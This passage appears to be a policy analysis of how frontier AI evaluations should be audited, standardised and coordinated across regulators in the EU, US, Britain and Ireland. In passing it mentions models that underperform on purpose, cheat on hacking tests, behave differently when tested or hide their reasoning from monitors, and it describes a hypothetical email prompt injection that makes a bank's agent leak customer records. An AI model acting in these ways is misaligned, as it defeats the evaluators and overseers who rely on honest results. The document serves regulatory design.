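Paskov and colleagues wanted the EU to give the work of keeping evaluations good to a standing taskforce of independent experts. It would sit within one of the bodies that the EU's AI Act set up, either the scientific panel, which excludes people from industry, or the advisory forum, which admits them. They gave it three main duties:

- Matching risks to tests: the taskforce would help keep an up-to-date list of the large-scale risks from general-purpose AI, and describe which experiments would show that each risk is present.
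- Setting standards: it would publish standards for evaluations and revise them regularly, perhaps every twelve months, and also say where a standard would not make anyone safer.
- Quality control: it would set rules of conduct for outside evaluators, approve them and review their fitness, and audit the methods and results of evaluations by developers, outside evaluators and the EU's own AI Office, both before and after a model's release.

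Aligning evaluation standards among developers, AI safety institutes and international standards bodies is "not a primary duty" of the taskforce. The taskforce should do so only where this doesn't compromise its independence or the quality of its standards.

Most of this ranking passes the purpose, handover and conflict tests. A European taskforce could tell a good evaluation from a bad one even if no other country agreed with its standards, and international bodies could do much of the work of aligning standards. The conflict is plausible too, because a text that everyone can sign may well be weaker than one written by experts alone. But portability is one of the four qualities, and a test that only the taskforce's own staff can run isn't portable. It would make more sense to treat shared software and formats as part of standard-setting, and only the negotiations with foreign bodies as a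 secondary duty.

The three main duties also differ in how easily the regulator could delegate them. Other experts could list the risks, and a committee elsewhere could draft the standards. But if nobody audits evaluations, a developer can cite the standards and still test badly. Paskov and colleagues similarly worry that standards could give a false sense of security, especially since it is difficult to find out whether they work. (They also fear that too much procedure would deter new evaluators from a field short of talent.) Of the three duties, auditing evaluations therefore looks most like a core function.

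The proposed placement of the taskforce is awkward because the taskforce would audit the AI Office's evaluations while belonging to a body that advises and supports that office. It would need firm protection when reporting unwelcome findings.

### Who checks the checkers

The idea of policing evaluators comes from American accounting. After scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Listed companies still pay private firms to audit their accounts. The board sets standards for the audits, registers the firms, inspects their work and can punish bad auditors, up to barring them from auditing listed companies.

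Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a private non-profit body, so that it could pay better than a government department, but government would have final approval of its standards. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To guard against capture, they suggest that several governments appoint its board members, many of them from outside the AI and auditing industries. Its methods would include having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. This could reveal serious faults that the first auditor missed, which a count of completed audits would not show.

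A small oversight body can supervise many auditors, but it needs a settled definition of a good audit. Accountants have detailed standards for this, but Brundage and colleagues say that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. They also acknowledge that, even after the reforms, financial auditing has struggled with conflicts of interest and with a focus on procedure that can miss larger problems.

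### ARI's line between compliance and adequacy

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law. The blueprint models its supervision of private verifiers on the board, but gives the government far more of the checking. The law would cover a handful of developers and five areas of risk: biological, nuclear or similar weapons, hacking, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that act beyond human control.

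The blueprint distinguishes compliance checks, which test whether a developer follows its own safety framework, from adequacy checks, which test whether that framework is good enough. For ARI, a framework is good enough if it meets the federal minimum standards then in force. Private verifiers may eventually do compliance checks under government supervision, but never adequacy checks. ARI reasons that compliance is a technical question about a fixed, published text, whereas judging adequacy is a matter of public policy because it also shapes the next set of standards.

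Adequacy checks and compliance checks are not entirely distinct. ARI's adequacy check also compares a document with a published text, and checking compliance can require a good deal of judgement. Suppose a framework promises thorough tests of hacking ability. One verifier might confirm only that tests took place. Another might ask whether the model had enough time and the right tools, and whether it cheated. Only the second has checked the quality of the evaluation, and it isn't obvious that the law would require anyone to do this. ARI wants each framework to explain why its testing methods are sufficient, so the adequacy check would cover the choice of method. A statute should probably add that a compliance check includes the quality of each test.

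A better reason for a public body to judge whether developers' frameworks are adequate is that mistakes in these judgments are harder to catch than mistakes about compliance. The next examiner may notice that a verifier wrongly found a developer compliant. But if an examiner wrongly approves a lax framework, every later compliance check will use that framework as its standard and won't reveal the mistake.

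ARI sees no healthy market for verifiers today, so the government would begin by doing everything itself. Private verifiers would enter one risk area at a time, and only after a designated official had certified that there were enough accredited verifiers. The table applies the three phases to an imagined industry of six developers, with one round of examinations in all five areas.

| Phase | Who examines a developer in each area | Government examinations | Private examinations |
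|---|---|---|---|
| One | The government | 30 | 0 |
| Two | The government, and an accredited verifier that the developer chooses | 30 | 30 |
| Three | A verifier that the developer chooses, and another that the government assigns | A permanent share | The rest of the 60 |

ARI expects the government to have the competence to examine everyone but probably not the capacity. Its workload falls only in phase three. In phase two, the government and a verifier both examine the same thing, so the government can find out which verifiers are good before it relies on them.

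Even then the government would carry out some of the examinations in every area and every round. This keeps its examiners in practice, lets them repeat a verifier's work and gives them results of their own to compare it with. ARI doesn't say what share of the examinations the government should do, but the size matters. A tenth of the 60 examinations would be six, or roughly one per area. If the government's biologists examined only one of the six developers in each round, they would soon know little about the other five.

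The rules on money and staff are meant to keep verifiers independent. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, and the fund would pay the verifiers. No verifier could earn more than a certain percentage of its revenue from one developer. Verifiers and the government's own teams would rotate, and there would be limits on moving between examiner and developer jobs. If two examinations differed markedly, the regulator would investigate, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

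The fund stops a developer from withholding payment, but the developer can still choose a lenient verifier. In phases two and three the developer still picks one of the two examiners, and developers may not pick a strict verifier again. The second examiner limits the damage. Rotating examiners helps prevent cosy relationships, but examiners must then learn a new company's systems each time.

The revenue cap is hard to apply in such a small industry. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, concern usually starts when a single client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. If six developers paid equal fees, a verifier that served all of them and nobody else would get almost 17% of its revenue from each. Either the verifier would have to find other clients or the cap would have to be higher, which is presumably why ARI wants to adjust the cap to the size of the market.

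ARI also treats liability as a way to steer the market. To encourage new firms to enter, verifiers could have some protection from lawsuits while the government also examines the area they cover. That protection would shrink once the public depends mainly on the verifier's work.

### The case for relying more on private auditors

Brundage and colleagues would have private organisations do most of the examining from the start, with governments setting minimum requirements, accrediting auditors and punishing negligent ones. They argue that most governments have persistent trouble hiring and keeping the necessary experts and can't keep up with the technology. They also think it unwise to concentrate oversight of AI in one institution. A government that both writes the rules and examines everyone could misuse its position, and a single examiner's blind spots would affect the whole industry.

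Their auditors would do more than ARI's verifiers. They would compare a company's practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice, so they would also judge whether some of those policies were good enough. They would examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of its best-known product can still miss a riskier model that only staff use. For example, an audit of ChatGPT would have missed the models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face.

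The proposal also has a useful scale for how much an audit can establish:

| Assurance level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the audit can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal information about it | Some honest errors |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | More of the models' workings, internal records, safety cases, interviews with staff | More errors, including signs that a model underperforms on purpose |
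| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and detailed records | Subtle errors, and some deception by the company |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything needed to understand the company's systems, hardware and management | Active attempts by the company to deceive |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only level 1 could be achieved immediately, and they counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at that level. They expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year and thought that the two highest levels still needed research. So for now, an auditor largely has to assume that the company is honest. A regulator that can demand documents and punish false answers is in a somewhat better position, though it would face the same technical limits.

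The disagreement with ARI depends mainly on two open questions. The first is whether a government can hire enough good examiners, which ARI thinks is possible if Congress allows special pay and hiring rules like those of a national laboratory. The second is whether private auditors would stay independent of a few very rich clients. Brundage and colleagues themselves cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want research on other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026. Several members of the group work for organisations that could do such audits, including Apollo Research, METR and the testing company UL Solutions.

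Commercial arrangements can already distort AI evaluation scores. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, according to research cited by Dave and colleagues. A company that tests many versions and publishes the best score benefits from luck. In a side experiment, Dave and colleagues let the simulated evaluator sell extra attempts and early access to new benchmarks. The gap between scores and customer satisfaction widened slightly in both runs with language models, but two runs are far too few to support a conclusion.

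### Illinois's audit duty

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Advocates wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state kept it in its final law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

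In Illinois, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though it may forbid the auditor from taking notes or removing documents from the building. The lead auditor must sign the results, which may improve the audits, since Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that such signatures have improved financial audits.

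But the act requires only a compliance check. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to publish a framework, follow it, and describe in it how the developer approaches ten subjects, such as risk thresholds and cybersecurity. The section doesn't set the thresholds, so a developer could pass by honestly describing weak ones and keeping to them.

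The audit rules don't provide for accreditation, rotation or a fee fund either. The developer chooses the auditor and sends the state a copy of the report, from which it may first remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security. In ARI's terms, Illinois will start with a single verifier chosen by the developer and no government examiner, an arrangement ARI doesn't allow in any phase. The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but these hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

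Finding auditors may also be hard. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, predicts that the requirements will shrink the pool of auditors considerably in the short term. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The delay until 2028 gives both groups time to learn, and the first reports will provide some evidence about whether private audits find anything.

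### What the Boeing 737 MAX shows about delegation

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a case of delegated safety checks failing. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Key FAA officials did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development and extended it to low-speed flight. Brundage and colleagues conclude that commercial pressure overrode safety concerns, and that self-certification and delegated audits create dangerous conflicts of interest.

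Some of the proposed rules for AI would have helped. Boeing's checkers worked for a company that wanted the aircraft in service, and both ARI and Illinois would rule out an examiner with that interest. But independence would not have solved the problem of the changed software, because a company can alter a version after an honest and competent examiner has approved it. Frontier models change far more often than aircraft, so an annual audit like the one in Illinois could be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to lapse when those conditions change.

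The FAA also kept legal responsibility for certification while losing track of important facts about the aircraft. ARI's permanent share of examinations is meant to prevent this failure, but it would work only if the government's examiners saw enough of each developer to notice an unreported change.

The comparison with Boeing is imperfect in several ways. Boeing's checkers were its own employees, while ARI's verifiers and the Illinois auditors would come from outside. OpenAI's internal review of its training runs is a closer parallel, although no regulator has delegated anything to OpenAI. Aviation also had detailed rules, built up over decades of accidents, that a good examiner could have used to catch the fault. In AI, an examiner could do everything right and still be working from a poor standard, so it is more important that someone keeps judging adequacy.

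Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, but nobody can recall an AI model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers. Unlike an aircraft, a model might also behave differently when it is being tested, so even an independent examiner with full access could approve a dangerous one. Rules about examiners' fees or rotation would not prevent this.

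## Guidance and minimum standards for developers

An examiner needs criteria for judging whether a safety framework is adequate, and developers want to know those criteria before they spend months on tests. Guidance is anything a regulator tells developers and evaluators about what it expects of them, from a remark in a meeting to a rule enforced by a fine.

### Four levels of guidance

Suppose a regulator wants developers to find out whether a model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It could phrase this expectation in at least four ways. The wording in the table is invented.

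| Level | How the requirement might read | What a developer could be penalised for |
|---|---|---|
| Informal advice | An official in a meeting: "Your biology questions look too easy. Have you tried a trial with novices?" | Nothing |
| Published expectation | "We expect developers to test how much a model helps novices, and to explain their method." | Nothing directly. If the law also contains a general duty to keep risks acceptable, ignoring the expectation may be evidence of a breach |
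| Code that earns a presumption of compliance | The law: "Developers must keep the risk of biological misuse acceptable." The code: "A controlled trial with at least 100 novices is sufficient testing." | Breaking the legal duty. A developer may skip the trial if it can show that another method is as good |
| Binding minimum standard | "No developer may deploy a model before running a controlled trial with at least 100 novices." | Skipping the trial, even if the model is harmless |

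The binding standard is the easiest to enforce, but a developer can meet it by running the trial even if the novices had too little time to reveal the danger. A general duty alongside the standard would close this gap. Under the code, the regulator can still argue that the risk was unacceptable, though how easily it can overturn the presumption depends on the statute.

The United States relies mostly on informal advice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, is the American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute. By May 2026, all five major American developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, including for biological risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI then gives the developers feedback, which they have no legal duty to follow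 (Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). A draft bill in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would also have CAISI publish voluntary guidelines and best practices (FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*).

The EU presumes that companies comply with the law if they follow standards from its appointed standards bodies, and its AI Act lets frontier developers rely on a code of practice until those standards are published. Some American senators want binding requirements. In 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing, with daily fines for developers that refuse, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that in October 2026 Maria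 Cantwell proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write safety standards that cover chemical and biological threats.

A law can also impose heavy fines without setting much of a standard. Under the House draft, large developers would publish a safety plan, and licensed auditors would check every six months whether they follow it. Failing to comply could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But, as in Illinois, the auditors would mostly be checking whether the developer did what its own plan promised. A company that promised a trial with 100 novices and ran one with 80 could be fined heavily, while a competitor that promised a short quiz and gave it might pay nothing.

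### Principles first, rules later

How binding a requirement is and how specific it is are separate choices, since a binding statute can be vague and a voluntary standard can set out precise requirements over hundreds of pages. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines how specific the requirements for frontier developers should be.

Driving laws illustrate the choice between rules and principles. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. Lawmakers set the limit in advance and a camera can check it, whereas drivers decide for themselves what speed is reasonable and somebody judges afterwards whether they chose well. Rules give more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date, and companies may look for loopholes. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran cleaner during emissions tests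 than on the road. Principles need fewer updates and leave room for better methods, but they cost more to enforce, and a biased regulator can more easily abuse them.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties should watch closely how developers meet these principles, and governments should urgently build up regulators' expertise. Rules should follow as good practice becomes clear. The argument has seven premises:

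- Experts understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly. A detailed rule could therefore miss the danger or burden companies for nothing.
- Many safety practices are new. Lawmakers can't prescribe the right behaviour before anyone knows what it is.
- Developers are best placed to invent better practices, because they employ many of the leading researchers and have full access to their own models. A rule that fixed today's method would give them little reason to improve on it.
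- Developers' incentives differ from the public's. Competition pushes them to spend too little on safety, so someone must oversee how they interpret a principle.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information, and would write poor rules.
- Regulators can judge a company's practice more easily than they can write detailed rules for it.
- Frontier developers are few and rich enough to live with legal uncertainty.

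Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who disputes any of these premises may prefer more rules. They also admit that the premise about incentives can support either side, since a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle honestly might also game a rule.

They would keep even voluntary standards for dangerous-capability tests fairly abstract, because the best way to draw out a model's hidden abilities can differ from model to model, and the developer's own staff know the most about how to do it. The vaguest version of the duty would require only adequate testing methods. A somewhat firmer version would name the kinds of abilities to test for, involve independent parties and require that the results inform the decision to release. Some other duties could become specific rules immediately. For example, a rule could list the categories of information developers must report.

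The argument depends heavily on the premise that judging individual cases is easier than writing general rules. This is plausible, since an engineer can often see that one bridge is unsafe without being able to write a building code for all bridges. But when every developer chooses its own method, the regulator may have to understand, for example, five kinds of biology trial well enough to reject any of them. It must also give reasons for a rejection, and other developers will treat those reasons as a rule once they hear of them. A regulator could publish its reasons, with company secrets removed, so that rules develop from its decisions.

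Regulation sometimes moves from rules to principles. American nuclear regulators began with specific rules, but these failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island, and the industry found them too burdensome. From the 1990s the regulators moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues point out an important difference from AI, which is that early nuclear regulators knew more than the companies because nuclear power came out of military research.

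### The argument after two years

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and that these informed binding law in the EU, California and New York. But the state laws mostly just require developers to have a framework. As ARI points out, they don't guarantee that its contents are adequate.

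The premise that risks change quickly has held up well. A 2024 protocol for testing models' hacking ability would already need an overhaul, because models now cheat on such tests and often suspect they are being tested.

The United States still lacks the close oversight that was supposed to accompany the principles. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, and Britain's institute has almost six times as much, according to Transformer. The US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the model went offline, but the findings had little influence.

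Developers also lack published principles to work from. ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The benchmark that determines which models the government's voluntary reviews cover will also be classified, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the scheme gives officials a say in who gets early access to a model, which they could use against companies they are in conflict with.

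None of this fairly tests Schuett and colleagues' proposal, which calls for public principles and a competent overseer. But it does suggest a risk that a government could give itself discretion quickly and then take years to hire people who would use it well.

The premise that public bodies know too little is weaker in Britain than in the United States. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Britain may therefore be able to write good rules sooner, though its institute has no power to impose them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) applies the same reasoning to Britain and recommends principles and a regulator free to adapt its rules as the technology changes.

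*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) proposes a scale for grading countries' laws that gives the top mark for safety standards to those that are comprehensive and highly specific, with detailed technical requirements. A law along the lines Schuett and colleagues suggest would score badly at first because its standards would be vague. The scale is a reasonable measure of how much a government has written down, but a country could also score well on it by specifying the wrong test in great detail.

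### ARI's rising floor

ARI would set binding minimum standards from the beginning and revise them in cycles. First, developers file their safety frameworks, and the regulator publishes them all in a catalogue. In each cycle, it derives the standards from developers' commitments, CAISI's technical analysis, independent research and its own examiners' findings. Industry contributes evidence, but the regulator decides, and it may not simply adopt the average of current practice. When a developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator can require something similar of all developers in the next cycle.

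ARI allows technical requirements to be relaxed as the science improves, but never the margin of safety they give the public. Suppose the first standard requires trials with 100 novices because smaller trials would miss a dangerous model more than 5% of the time. If a better method needs only 40 novices to keep the miss rate at or below 5%, the regulator may lower the number. It may not accept a method that misses a dangerous model 10% of the time, even at a hundredth of the cost. The regulator may also add to the original five areas of risk but may not remove any of them.

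ARI wants a ratchet, a rule that lets standards be tightened but not loosened, because developers can now weaken their own commitments whenever they like. A ratchet also makes political sense, because it spares the regulator an argument. After several quiet years, companies will say that the standards are excessive, and the regulator will find it hard to reply because its success consists of disasters that didn't happen.

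The floor causes difficulty when a standard proves mistaken. If a requirement is useless, the regulator can drop it, because the public loses no protection. But a requirement that gives a little protection at an enormous cost would have to stay or be replaced by something equally protective. Some standards also reduce one risk but increase another. For example, requiring developers to train models not to write down harmful plans might reduce misuse but teach the models to hide their reasoning from monitors. ARI doesn't explain whether the floor applies to each risk separately or to all of them together.

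Measurement errors are even more awkward. Suppose the regulator believed that the trial missed 5% of dangerous models and later finds that it missed 20%. If the floor is the intended 5%, developers may have to meet a standard that nobody knows how to meet. If the floor is the actual 20%, the public has less protection than anyone thought, and the ratchet preserves only that lower level of protection. A court would probably have to decide which floor applies, with little to guide it.

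A ratchet can also discourage improvement. A regulator that can't reverse a mistake may hesitate to raise the minimum standard on promising but uncertain evidence. A developer with a better safeguard may keep quiet about it to avoid a new duty, although a rich developer might advertise it in the hope that the duty would burden its rivals. The American move from rules to principles in nuclear regulation would have been difficult under ARI's plan, because the regulators would first have had to show that no safety margin would fall.

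The plan's only remedy for a mistaken standard is that the whole law expires after nine years unless Congress renews it, with reviews in the later years. That is a very long time to keep a mistaken standard for frontier AI. It would be safer to let the regulator lower a margin earlier, but only if an independent panel agrees and the reasons are made public. Those conditions would still make it hard for developers to weaken the standards quietly.

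### Whether there is enough science to write standards

Some people doubt that anyone can write good standards yet. Developers of safety cases in other industries can use established texts, such as ISO 26262 for cars and Britain's 1992 safety-case regulations for offshore installations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes the lack of relevant standards for frontier AI and treats this as an important problem for future research.

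OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that would leave most of this work to CAISI. Developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. CAISI would work with developers, academics and security agencies to determine how to measure that. It would also write standards for outside assessors and, once it had enough expertise, test the most capable models before release. It couldn't block a model, and if it missed the deadline for an evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wants CAISI to take on these duties gradually, as it gains staff and money.

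In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, examines this proposal clause by clause. Khan objects that the duties it lists have to be carried out in sequence, and that the later ones depend on methods that don't exist. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and even tests for hacking and biological weapons lack agreed methods. The proposal also never defines "severe risk", although its duties on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. As a warning, Khan notes that four years after the United States passed its 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

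The order of the steps matters because OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Congress could replace them immediately, while CAISI might need years to develop its methods. Until then, developers could be free of the state rules without workable federal ones.

Khan also worries about who shapes the tests. If developers supply the measurements and help to design the benchmarks, they largely decide what counts as dangerous, however the statute is worded. In Khan's words, "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." Khan accepts that CAISI needs the developers' knowledge, but wants it to publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over the text. Binding rules would also have to go through the public consultation that American administrative law requires. Consultation protects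 against capture, but it makes it much harder to revise AI rules as quickly as many people want.

Broadband Breakfast reports that the House draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or harmful autonomous action. That definition is precise enough for a court to apply after a disaster, but before release an examiner still has to decide whether a given score on a biology test makes such harm foreseeable.

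The objection is therefore strong against standards that fix a passing score, especially for loss of control, but much weaker against standards for how developers test and what they disclose. A regulator could already require the access and disclosures that Paskov and colleagues want. Khan considers transparency the part of OpenAI's proposal that is closest to ready, because the companies' existing reports and California's law provide templates. For biological weapons, it is probably too early to fix the number of novices in a test, but not too early to require every developer to run some controlled test with novices and let an outsider check the design.

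### Whether an adviser can judge

A regulator that writes guidance also has to answer questions about it. When a developer sends in a draft safety case and asks whether the biology section is good enough, a helpful official will want to reply. But replying makes it harder for the official to spot flaws in the finished case. It also leads the developer to expect approval for following the advice, and the developer would have a fair complaint if the regulator penalised it instead. Large companies may get more of this help than small ones because they have staff to attend every meeting.

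The conflict is greater when the advice is more private and specific. A published expectation applies to all developers and does not say how any one of them should meet it, so an examiner can apply it without defending an earlier opinion. Comments on one developer's draft compromise the examiner much more.

Safety regulators and auditors in other fields differ in how much they help the organisations they assess. Nuclear regulators follow the IAEA's advice to avoid prescribing solutions to operators. US law forbids accounting firms to keep the books of listed companies they audit. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration discusses the design of drug trials with the companies whose results it will later judge, and can agree to a design in writing beforehand. It can depart from the agreement if a substantial scientific issue about the drug's safety or effectiveness emerges after testing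 has begun. Agreeing on a design in advance spares companies from running expensive trials that the agency would reject, and the written record shows what the agency promised.

A regulator could give AI developers written advice on their evaluations, as drug regulators do for trials. This could spare fast-moving developers from having to repeat a bad evaluation. But a developer may change a model between the advice and the decision, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same after the trial. The regulator would therefore have to say which version its advice applied to and let the advice lapse when the model changed.

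CAISI can advise freely today because it has no power to judge. Under OpenAI's plan, it would recommend safeguards for one model and might well evaluate the same safeguards in the next. The harm would be limited because CAISI couldn't block a release, but its published findings could still be biased in favor of the safeguards it had recommended.

The proposals for keeping examiners independent would only partly help. ARI would base a standing team on the way the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. People who see a company every week will give informal advice whether or not the law allows it. ARI would also rotate examiners, so that a new team would judge what the old one recommended. This is useful, though the new team may be reluctant to embarrass its colleagues. Khan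 wants cooling-off periods and rules on when staff must step aside, because CAISI will have to hire from the companies it evaluates. These rules would stop someone from judging a former employer's model, but they don't address advice the person gave as an official.

A cleaner solution is for a separate body to comment on individual drafts. The regulator has to set the minimum standards itself, but advising a single developer doesn't require its legal authority. Under Australia's plan, for example, the safety institute could advise developers while the new regulator judged them. The institute would have to tell developers that its advice doesn't bind the regulator, and the regulator would have to learn from the institute's work without treating its encouragement as proof that a developer meets the standards.

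## Coordination with other regulators, agencies and countries

If Australia's safety institute advised developers while a separate regulator judged them, the two would have to keep each other informed. A frontier regulator would also deal with data protection authorities, financial supervisors, cybersecurity agencies and its counterparts abroad, since one model can cause trouble for all of them. A statute can cover these dealings with a single duty to coordinate, but the word can mean at least four things:

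- Sharing information: one body tells another what it knows, and neither has to change its plans. This is cheap, though companies may confide less if they don't know who will read what they say.
- Dividing work: the bodies agree who examines what, which spares a developer from answering the same questions twice. Something can go unexamined if each body thinks another is handling it.
- Agreeing common methods: the bodies use the same definitions, tests or report forms, so they can compare and reuse results. The negotiations can take years.
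- Acting jointly: the bodies run one test or investigation together, or announce one decision. They need compatible powers and timetables to do it.

### One incident, several authorities

Suppose a developer with its European headquarters in Dublin sells a model across the EU and in Britain. An Irish bank with a British branch uses the model to run an agent that answers customers' emails. An attacker hides instructions in an email, the agent follows them, and customers' records leak in both countries. At least five public bodies then have an interest in the incident.

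| Body | Who must tell it | What it would investigate | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Bank of Ireland | The bank | The bank's security and its use of AI | Whether the bank must change its systems or pay a fine |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | The bank, normally within 72 hours | How the personal data got out | Orders and fines under EU data law |
| Britain's Information Commissioner's Office | The bank, normally within 72 hours | The same, for the British branch | Orders and fines under British data law |
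| EU AI Office | The developer, if the incident is serious enough | Whether the model or its safeguards failed | Measures against the developer within the EU |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Nobody | The model, if the developer cooperates | Nothing binding |

No single body decides about the incident as a whole. The Central Bank can't repair the model, and the EU AI Office isn't responsible for the bank's careless settings. In Britain, no regulator has a general power to take the model off the market. The two data regulators may also reach different conclusions about the same leak. Within the EU, one country's data regulator can take the lead, but Britain has left that arrangement. Ireland's regulator leads for many technology companies and can relay the concerns of other EU regulators, according to A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026).

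The bodies may want different things in the first few days. A data regulator will want the bank to warn its customers quickly. A cybersecurity team may prefer to delay any warning until the developer has fixed the vulnerability, because other banks use the same agent and a public warning would point attackers to the flaw. Somebody has to settle this disagreement within hours, but no one has authority over all five bodies.

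Even the simplest coordination can fail for mundane reasons, as it did when OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal went to a general inbox. A named official who answers the phone at night might have been more useful than a long agreement.

Ireland's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026*, which the Irish parliament passed in July, lets two authorities sign a cooperation agreement that allows each to share information with the other and to stand back from a matter the other is handling. The confidentiality rules that bind the authority sharing information then also bind the one receiving it, so a bank supervisor, for example, can hand over internal records more safely. If an authority breaks the agreement, its decisions remain valid, and a company can't use the breach to escape a fine.

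An authority may leave a matter to another authority once it is satisfied that the other is performing functions "in relation to that matter". This is risky because the other authority may not be investigating the same question. For example, the Central Bank could leave the leak to the Data Protection Commission, which would trace the lost records, and nobody would check whether the bank's other agents had the same weakness.

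Shared methods could reduce some of the confusion. The European Commission plans guidelines on how the AI Act fits with other laws. A document on IPEX, a site where the EU's parliaments exchange information, gives joint guidelines with the European Data Protection Board as an example.

### Ireland's coordinator and Britain's voluntary forum

Ireland has created a body that mainly coordinates. It left most enforcement of the EU's AI Act to existing regulators, and The Irish Times (2026) counts 15 national competent authorities. Fifteen bodies form 105 pairs, so a hub has obvious attractions. Under the Irish act, the AI Office of Ireland has six main functions:

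- coordinating the authorities so that they apply the EU's rules consistently
- helping them to cooperate and share information, and supporting their joint investigations and enforcement
- giving them access to technical, legal and regulatory expertise
- promoting AI innovation and literacy
- making the public more aware of AI and of their rights and duties under EU law
- advising the minister on request

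The Office is also the country's single point of contact for the EU. It keeps a register of AI incidents and has to run a forum for the authorities.

A February 2026 draft would have also made the Office a market surveillance authority. In Ireland, these authorities can inspect premises, demand technical documents and training data, and prohibit or seize products. The Bill published in June dropped that role. The law firm William Fry pointed out that this created a legal problem, because the EU's AI Act requires the single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority. The Oireachtas still passed the Bill unamended, and Mondaq's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed Into Law* (2026) reported an intention to restore the role through secondary legislation.

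The Office lost a legal basis that a later government could have used to give it real powers. It lost little immediate authority, since even the February draft gave it no sector to supervise, and the explanatory notes treated the role as a technical step.

William Fry's analysis on the legal site Mondaq (2026) describes the Office's remaining leverage as "coordinative, advisory, and reputational." The Office's best asset is probably information, because authorities must send it copies of the serious incident reports they receive. It could notice that one model had failed at both a bank and a hospital when neither supervisor knew about the other case, but it couldn't make either supervisor act. There will be few reports at first, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

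The Office has some protection from political pressure. The minister can order it to follow government policy on AI, but not in its coordination, cooperation and expertise functions. A minister who wanted to attract AI companies would therefore have to find a subtler way to discourage a joint investigation. (The minister also appoints the board and provides the money.)

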